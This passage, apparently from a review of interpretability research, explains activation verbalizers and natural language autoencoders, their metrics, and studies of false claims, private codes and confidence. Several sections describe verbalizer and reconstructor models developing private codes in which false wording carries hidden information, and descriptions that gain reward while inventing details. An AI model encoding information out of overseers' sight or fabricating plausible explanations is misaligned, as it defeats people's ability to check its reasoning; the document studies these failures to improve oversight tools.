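2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each one.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate, which yields a squared error.
4. Regression adjusts the reconstructor's weights to make those errors smaller.
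5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that had the smallest errors.

The reconstructor can be trained by regression because its output is a list of numbers, and calculus can be used to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The verbalizer outputs words, and the error does not vary smoothly from one word to another, so the verbalizer has to learn by trying several descriptions and comparing their errors. Suppose that three descriptions of the same hidden state lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely.

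**Keeping the text readable.** The squared error does not depend on whether a person can understand the description. The two models could settle on a private code, and in early experiments without a warm start some runs did turn into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of an earlier version. In a replication on the open model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, multiplied this divergence by 0.01 and measured it from the version that the warm start had produced. Leaving out some rescaling, the reward is

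r = −‖h − ĥ‖² − 0.01 × KL.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by altering them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing quality still declined over training.

### How much of the hidden state a description recovers

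A squared error means little without something to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered with h̄ would score 0.

Suppose the target had produced only two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. From the descriptions, the reconstructor estimates (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8). The squared errors are

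0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08
0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20

Their average is 0.14, so FVE = 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72.

The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each doubling of the number of training steps added a similar amount to FVE, so progress slowed as training went on.

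These figures measure how much of the hidden state can be reconstructed from the text, but not how much of that text is insight into the target. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore score well by recovering and repeating the recent text. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes quote this text, but quotation doesn't dominate their descriptions. FVE is also a poor way to compare verbalizers for different targets. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they conveyed known facts.

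The squared error also leaves out the target's prediction. The toy network computed the hidden state (0.85, 0.55) for a loan applicant and refused the loan because 2 × 0.85 − 0.55 = 1.15 was above 1. One description might lead to the estimate (0.95, 0.55) and another to (0.75, 0.55). Both have a squared error of 0.01, so they earn the same reward. But in the network's last step, the first estimate gives 1.35 and a refusal, while the second gives 0.95 and a loan. A perfect reconstruction would preserve everything that the later layers take from this hidden state. When the reconstruction is imperfect, training favours whatever accounts for most of the variation between hidden states, and a small difference that decides the outcome may contribute almost nothing to that variation.

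Bazzani and Mossing added another signal to reduce false claims. For the final 50 rounds of training, a language model judged each description against the original text and four sampled continuations of it, and true, specific claims earned a higher reward. Because of the continuations, predicted text directly affected the reward, although a claim about what comes next can be right without identifying why. The judge gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. When Bazzani and Mossing used a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

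They also found that better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all their tests rose steeply over the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the target's answer to a maths problem and conveyed less about when a book excerpt was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help recover the hidden state may gradually displace those that would help a person investigating the model.

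## Whether a description reports the model or the describer's own knowledge

Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant who works for a firm called Harrow Freight, and a verbalizer describes one of the model's hidden states as "the employer is close to bankruptcy". The application contains no information about the firm except its name. The target model may have learned of the firm's troubles during training and represented them in that hidden state. But the verbalizer may also have recovered the name from the hidden state and added the troubles from its own training, or it may have guessed. The lender learns something about the target model only if the claim about bankruptcy came from the hidden state.

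Information is privileged if someone can learn it from the target's hidden states but not from the text the target received. For example, the target's association of the name Harrow Freight with bankruptcy is privileged, but the name itself is not, because it appears in the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which also excludes anything a user could learn by prompting the target. They tested whether verbalizers convey such information, and whether the usual benchmarks could detect it if they did.

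### Answering from the text alone

The simplest check is to compare the verbalizer with a text-only baseline, a language model that receives the same text but no hidden state. If the baseline performs equally well, the question did not require access to the hidden state.

Millicent Li and colleagues ran this baseline on six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. For example, the target read a short passage that mentioned a country, and the question asked for the country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and verbalizer. The team tested a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA questions and answers, as well as Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and requires no training. An answer counted as correct if the right fact appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers, including those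 from a further experiment with recovered text, described below.

| Question | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Recovered text | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
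| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The trained verbalizer did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes and worse on food, but they were level on average. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline scored higher, 0.68 to 0.61. The Patchscopes figure is unstable. Running the same Llama evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel raised the average from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still below the baseline.

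The verbalizer never received the passage, so it must have obtained the country from the hidden states. It could then have supplied the currency from its own training, as the text-only model did. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reads anything from the hidden states beyond what was in the input. The scores also don't show that the currency came from the verbalizer. The target and verbalizer were versions of the same model and had learned the same currencies, so the answer would be the same from either.

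### Recovering the text from the hidden states

A defender of verbalizers might object that the comparison is unfair, because the text-only model had the passage and the verbalizer did not. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore measured how much of the passage could be recovered from the hidden states. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from the target model's hidden states at layer 15.

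With the hidden states from every position, this model recovered new passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. The best score with only the last token's hidden state was 13, and the recovered sentences kept the structure of the originals but often lost the details. For example, a film's United States release date changed from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003, and a team's move into Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium.

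The researchers then gave the text recovered from all positions to an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on hidden states. It averaged 0.64 on the six question sets, the same as the trained verbalizer. When given text recovered from only a single hidden state, it still matched Patchscopes on about half of the sets.

A verbalizer that receives the hidden states from every position can still answer from the text when the text itself is withheld, because nearly the whole passage can be recovered from those states. The experiment shows that verbalizers could do as well by reconstructing the passage before they answer, but it doesn't establish that they do this.

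### Facts about invented people

To find out whose knowledge a description contains, researchers need facts that one model has learned and the other has not. Millicent Li and colleagues made some up. Their dataset, PersonaQA, covers 72 invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The team trained the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They then gave it only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked a verbalizer about that person's attributes. The dataset has three versions:

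- In the original version, the attributes fit common associations with the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same people have one another's attributes. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The trained verbalizer was naming the country that each person's name suggested, so its lead over the text-only model on the original version is not evidence of privileged information. It named the right country for 72% of people on that version, while the text-only model managed 36%. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's score fell to 3%, but 94% of those same answers matched the original countries, which this target had not learned for these people. The text-only model had scored lower on the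 original version partly because its longer answers often ran past the 20-token limit.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled version, with 27% for board games, but it had several attempts at each question. It inserts the hidden state at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and the question counts as answered if any output is right. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 19%.

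On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on every attribute, even though the target had learned the facts. When prompted directly, the target completed 50% to 92% of them correctly, depending on the attribute. These verbalizers therefore failed to report facts that the target could produce.

The scores of zero don't show why the verbalizer failed. A verbalizer can read from a hidden state only what it contains, and the target may not retrieve Brixuna's favorite sport from its weights while it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A follow-up experiment suggests that this was part of the problem. It used a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target learned about all 200 people, while the verbalizer learned about 160 and was tested on the other 40. The verbalizer averaged 0.24, and a probe trained on the target's hidden states scored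 about the same, at 0.25. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10. The hidden states seem to have contained only traces of the facts, and once the verbalizer had learned the vocabulary of answers, it found about as much as the probe did. Millicent Li and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that a verbalizer may need training on the same kind of data as its target.

They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had learned about the fantasy people and the target, an ordinary Llama model, had not. A verbalizer that only translated hidden states would have scored zero, but the two methods gave the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but none can have come from the target. A specific and correct statement in a description is therefore not evidence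 that the target had learned it.

Verbalizers with broader training have since done somewhat better. *Activation Oracles* used a new version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled attributes. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full range of training tasks. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, though the broader training made no clear difference for that model. Nobody knows how high a perfect verbalizer would score on this test. In a related dataset, a probe reached only 25%. The target models' recall of the facts also depended on the question format, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

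### Whether a model explains itself best

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues found evidence for their privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. This suggests that verbalizers don't rely only on general knowledge. If they did, the choice of starting model would matter little, and a larger model would probably do better.

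A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to explain the original model scored 76 out of 100 on entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and 50 on complete hidden states. After training on the same explanations, Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 70 and 21, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 and 13. The copy also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on dictionary entries, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own lower final score.

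Copies also predicted the effects of interventions better. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a copy of Qwen predicted the exact result of replacing a hidden state in 64% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 54%. For removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, the figures were 83% and 58%. Qwen needed training for both tasks, since it scored only 5% and 9% without it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this pattern but attribute it to the architecture. A copy of the target already computes with hidden states in the target's format, whereas a different model first has to learn to convert them. On this reading, the copy's advantage comes from the shared format and does not imply a special ability to inspect itself.

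Two of Belinda Li and colleagues' results fit that reading. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77 on the dictionary entries, as high as the target's own copy. When the team trained the conversion into the 70B model's format in advance, that model's score rose from 64 to 74 on dictionary entries and from 13 to 34 on complete hidden states. They suggest that similarity between two models' hidden states predicts how well one explains the other. The hint task needs a different explanation because neither model received a hidden state. A copy of the target could work out how it would answer with and without the hint and report the difference. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call self-simulation, about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behavior.

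Evidence from models' written statements about themselves is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. Barez and colleagues cite a contrary study by Song and colleagues, in which models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at estimating other models'.

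Whether this advantage counts as introspection matters little to anyone who wants accurate descriptions, but the advantage makes testing harder. A copy of the target is the most accurate verbalizer, but it also shares the target's knowledge, so its guesses about the target will often be right for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. Using an unrelated model would separate these two sources of correct answers, but accuracy may fall sharply. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's hidden states, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six question sets, where Llama had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results across model families. Its shared verbalizer sometimes matched self-description on questions about the gist of a text, but it almost always did worse on specific facts.

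### Concepts that a verbalizer fails to report

A verbalizer can also leave out something that the hidden state contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The secret words were leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They then trained activation oracles, the question-answering verbalizers from *Activation Oracles*, on hidden states from different models and asked each oracle for the secret word.

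The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf", though one would expect it to be the best. For models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were much smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret, which were harder for every oracle.

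The blind spot was specific to the word the oracle was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. The information was still present in the oracle, since a probe on its own late hidden states identified the secret word far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, partly restored the missing answer.

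Bersia and Gaintseva trace the failure to how the oracle turns its hidden states into words, but they don't identify the exact computation. One possible reason is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training and no question concerned it, so training never penalized the oracle for ignoring it. They studied one model and five words in an artificial game, so the effect may not generalize. If it does, a verbalizer that a lender trains on a model with a hidden rule could be especially unlikely to mention that rule. A description that didn't mention debt would then be weak evidence that the hidden state contained nothing about debt.

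### What a benchmark has to control for

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles, partly to address text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the input text. In one test, the oracle receives hidden states from identical tokens that followed different text, and the testers check whether its answers differ meaningfully. For example, if two loan applications ended with the same sentence, an oracle that recovered only that sentence would describe both applications identically. An oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier text, because attention carries information from that text into the later hidden states.

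Other tests use questions that the text so far does not answer, such as which answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether it is about to revise its approach. On a task about revisions, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last hidden state and 2.10 when given the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than the target itself, Qwen3-8B, which was given the full text and asked the same question.

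That baseline had no special training for the task, though. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same objective as their oracle, and it performed about as well, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, it would mean that someone who already has the text gains little from the oracle. The hidden states could still contain the information, since a copy of the target computes the same hidden states when it reads the same text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, for predicting changed behavior, verbalizers gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

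A sound benchmark therefore needs a text-only baseline with the same starting model, similar training, the same answer length and the same number of attempts. It also needs answers that can't be predicted from the text. Answers computed from hidden states may still be predictable from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. They tested a simple classifier that received only the input embeddings of two names from the text. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model itself 46%.

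A test can use an artificially constructed hidden state so that no input text gives the answer away. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the hidden states for three words of an analogy and checked whether the descriptions named the fourth. When the third word's hidden state alone never evoked the answer, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined state still named it.

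The target and the verbalizer should also have learned different things, so that a correct answer has only one likely source. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest using facts that became known after one model's training ended, or inputs to which the two models would give different answers. A separate check, such as a probe, should confirm that the hidden state contains the answer, because otherwise a failure could come from either model. An average score over many concepts is not enough, since it can hide failures on single concepts.

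In the Harrow Freight case, the lender could train two copies of the target that differ only in that one learns the firm is failing and the other learns it is thriving. Both would process the same application, and the same verbalizer would describe their hidden states. If it produced "close to bankruptcy" for both, the lender could not infer from that phrase what either copy had learned. If the descriptions consistently matched what each copy had learned, the difference could only have come from the target, because the application and the verbalizer were the same.

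## Why a description can reconstruct a hidden state and still be false

Every description from a natural language autoencoder comes with a score, which measures how well the reconstructor recovered the hidden state from that description alone. A description can score highly and still be false, because the score depends only on whether the text leads the reconstructor to the right hidden state, which a false text can do as well as a true one.

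### Swapping the labels

Suppose a lender's model produces the hidden state (1, 0) for applicants with high debts and (0, 1) for applicants who moved recently. A verbalizer correctly describes these states as "high debt" and "short stay". The reconstructor produces the same estimates from these descriptions as in the earlier FVE example. Now suppose a second verbalizer swaps the two labels and a second reconstructor swaps its estimates to match.

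| Hidden state | First description | Second description | Estimate from either | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | high debt | short stay | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | short stay | high debt | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 |

Every description from the second verbalizer is false, yet both pairs of models have an FVE of 0.72.

The same holds for any number of states and texts. Let V(h) be the description of hidden state h, R(z) the estimate from text z, and c a code that replaces each text with a different one, so that no two texts end up the same. The new verbalizer writes V′(h) = c(V(h)), and the new reconstructor reverses the code first, so R′(z) = R(c⁻¹(z)). Then

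R′(V′(h)) = R(c⁻¹(c(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The estimate and the error are the same for every hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require the text's meaning to be related to the hidden state.

A complete swap of labels is unlikely, and the derivation does not show that training will produce one. Both models learn from summaries in ordinary English during the warm start. If the verbalizer alone then began to write "short stay" for (1, 0), the reconstructor would return (0.4, 0.8), and the squared error would rise from 0.08 to 1.00. The readability penalty would also lower the reward. If the warm start left the verbalizer writing "high debt" for (1, 0) with probability 0.9 and "short stay" with probability 0.1, reversing these probabilities would give a KL divergence of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing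 used, the penalty would reduce the reward by about 0.018.

Neither safeguard involves checking whether a claim is true. If the warm start had trained the verbalizer to write "short stay" for (1, 0), the penalty for correcting the mistake would be the same 0.018. Real descriptions also contain many claims. If a few of them are enough for the reconstructor to produce roughly the right hidden state, the others can be false without making the reconstruction much worse.

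### Identifying a state and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a hidden state and describing what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction any worse.

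Two true phrases can differ in the same way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase indicates how the model arrived at Texas. A reconstructor that recovered nothing except Texas would do equally well with either. Šekrst and Geld concede that this is an idealization, since a real hidden state contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would lead to different estimates of it.

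Claims about what a state does can also help reconstruction. A model's hidden states may differ depending on whether it is about to soften bad news or has merely read an apology, and a claim about what the state does then helps to tell them apart. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such a claim raises the score by moving the estimate closer to the hidden state, whatever the claim means. The label swap supports their reply. Still, because the models begin with ordinary English, true wording may be more likely than false wording to move the estimate the right way. The score could therefore be some evidence that a description is true, but how much would have to be measured.

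### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer's descriptions for false claims. They used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split each description into claims about the text that the target model had processed and to classify each claim as correct or incorrect. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which was not in the passage. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text.

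They also deleted claims one at a time and reran the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score depends on how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims score best because they are usually the closest. The results varied so much between individual texts that Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same during training, though one would expect it to fall if training strongly favored true claims.

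Repetition of a claim across descriptions is another weak sign that it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in each text and found that claims recurring across them were more likely to be true. But neighboring hidden states contain much of the same information, so a verbalizer can produce the same false claim from each of them.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to compare every claim in the autoencoders' descriptions with the source text. The model classified between 76% and 93% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported, depending on the autoencoder, and those claims took up more than half of the descriptions' length.

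The same descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description answered multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One example suggests how a description can be informative and still contain false details. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader can tell that the text is about somebody's real name, and two of the surnames end much like the right one.

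The descriptions also conveyed more than the topic. In a harder test, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how likely a language model thought the correct answer was when given the right description, and compared this with the result when given the other text's description. Before reconstruction training, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the other description. After a few hundred training steps, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as likely.

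The judge checked the claims only against the text, so the figure of 76% to 93% doesn't measure how many are false about the hidden state. If the target model had learned that Harrow Freight was close to bankruptcy and a verbalizer reported this correctly, the judge would count the claim as unsupported. But wrong names and misquotations can't be justified this way, and they give readers reason to doubt the claims that nobody can check.

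Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three open models by the usual method. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. An index combining these two problems had a correlation with FVE of between 0.78 and 0.96. Because the index and FVE both rose over the same training runs, the correlation does not prove that better reconstruction requires more false claims, and the paper does not settle whether it does. Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders with different warm starts reconstructed hidden states about equally well, although some produced much less plausible descriptions.

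### Testing what the reconstruction depends on

A more direct approach is to change a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with an autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B, using the score

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor).

The cosine measures how closely the directions of the estimate ĥ and the hidden state h match, and the floor is its average value when the estimates and hidden states come from different texts. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and called the claim grounded if the score dropped by more than a set threshold. Suppose a description containing "debt of 45%" scores 0.84, and changing the figure to 20% lowers the score to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.05, the claim would not count as grounded, because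 the reconstruction hardly depends on the figure.

The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at that threshold. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These figures are lower bounds because the test misses many real dependencies. In a control experiment, it recovered a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Even so, the 0.84 score seems to depend mainly on the general meaning of the text, since it held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. Many details may not have been in the hidden state at all. After a correction for guessing, probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general topic with about 18%.

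The score can therefore be gamed, because someone can insert false claims that barely lower it.

A claim can also be grounded, meaning that the reconstructor relies on its wording, and still be false. Dingeto looked for such claims in small models trained on texts that a program generated by filling the slots of a fixed template, so the correct description of every hidden state was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording conveyed useful information. For the slots involved, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot that the target had not yet reached, so the hidden state could not have contained what the words appeared to report. It is as if a lender's verbalizer wrote "lives in Leeds" about every applicant with high debts, wherever they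 lived.

Dingeto confirmed that these codes were private by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so a worse reconstructor alone does not explain the drop.

This test can detect a code based on false meanings, which paraphrasing would leave intact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording and translating descriptions had a small effect that did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code based on the choice or order of words, but a French translation of "lives in Leeds" still mentions Leeds. One of their rewrites, which made the descriptions coherent partly by removing claims that contradicted one another, did reduce FVE substantially. They expected this loss because the rewrite removes information,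 but we would also expect it if some false claims help the reconstructor.

The artificial texts show that ordinary training can produce private codes, but they don't show that such codes are common in large systems. Dingeto attributes the low figure for the Qwen autoencoder mainly to details missing from the hidden state.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce false claims by giving the reconstructor a different task. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single best guess, and the lowest error it can achieve depends only on the average of the hidden states that fit the description. A description can therefore add useful information without lowering the error, and so go unrewarded. Suppose the hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the guess must also have length 1. The description is "horizontal", which is correct and leaves only the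 first two states. If the guess is (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

Flow-NLA adds random noise to the hidden state and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. If the noisy version lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the description "horizontal" to tell which of the two was the original hidden state. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

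| Target model | Released autoencoder | Retrained, usual reward | Retrained, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text. For predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, they were slightly worse on two of the three models and slightly better on the third. But most of their claims still lacked support. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the rise in unsupported claims seen under the usual reward, keeping their share near or below its level after the warm start. It is also still vulnerable to the label swap, because the new reconstructor can reverse any code before it removes the noise.

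Comparing claims with the text does rule out some swaps. Bazzani and Mossing added a factual reward at the end of training, which substantially raised the share of correct claims about the text. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the hidden states. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, for an announcement about a Korean language program that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola. The verbalizer trained with the reward throughout wrote of an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative.

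Because the factual reward does not score claims about the model's inner state, a verbalizer could learn to describe the application accurately and still invent reasons for the refusal. Readers might then trust the invented reasons more because everything they could check was correct.

Šekrst and Geld recommend that developers present claims about what a state does separately from other claims, and label them as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. They also suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others. This is a sensible precaution, but a claim isn't more likely to be wrong just because it is harder to check.

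### Asking the same question twenty times

A verbalizer's occasional fabrications would be less of a problem if users could recognize them. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether question-answering verbalizers can provide a reliable measure of confidence. A measure is calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They used target models that had each learned to keep one of 20 words secret, and collected 6,000 answers from each of four oracles with every method.

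One method prompts the oracle for a numerical confidence. Another samples 20 answers to the same question and uses the share that match the most common one as the confidence. A third, forced choice, gives the oracle the 20 possible words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

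| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles stated were useless for judging whether an answer was right, and one oracle reported 100 almost every time. Agreement among an oracle's sampled answers was a much better measure, and a handful of known secret words was enough to tune it further. In one example, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but 75% of its samples agreed on the right one and only 10% on the wrong one.

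Forced choice also identified the secret word about a quarter of the time when none of the 20 sampled answers contained it. This fits Bersia and Gaintseva's finding that an oracle can contain a word that its answers omit. But the method works only if the list of options includes the right answer. If a lender listed "high debt", "short stay" and "unstable employer" when the real reason was the applicant's postcode, forced choice would still select one of those three.

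Agreement between samples can reveal guesses that vary, but it can't reveal a consistent error. A verbalizer that had learned swapped labels would give the same false answer 20 times. Torrielli and colleagues could measure calibration because they knew every secret word. A lender can't do the same for explanations of its model's refusals, because it doesn't know the true reasons for them.

### Training the target to be readable

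The remedies so far leave the target model alone. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes it. During the target's training, developers attach simple linear classifiers to one of its layers, which must predict chosen facts about the text from the hidden state. Training then reduces

L = L_LM + w × L_facts,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_facts is the classifiers' loss, and w sets how much the facts matter. The target learns to keep those facts in a form that a probe can easily read. New probes, trained separately, then test whether this worked.

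On the artificial texts, it worked almost perfectly. New probes recovered all of the chosen facts, verbalizers trained on the new hidden states reported them correctly, and no private codes appeared. The target's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means that it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

The results were less complete for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected whether a word had occurred with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP increased the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which means the model gave the correct token 13% to 18% less probability.

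RECAP helped verbalizers less than probes. About 45% of the words the verbalizers reported had occurred in the text, up from 6% without RECAP, so more than half of their claims were still false. Using a larger reconstructor or directly rewarding true claims did not solve this problem. The probes were more useful as a check because they distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

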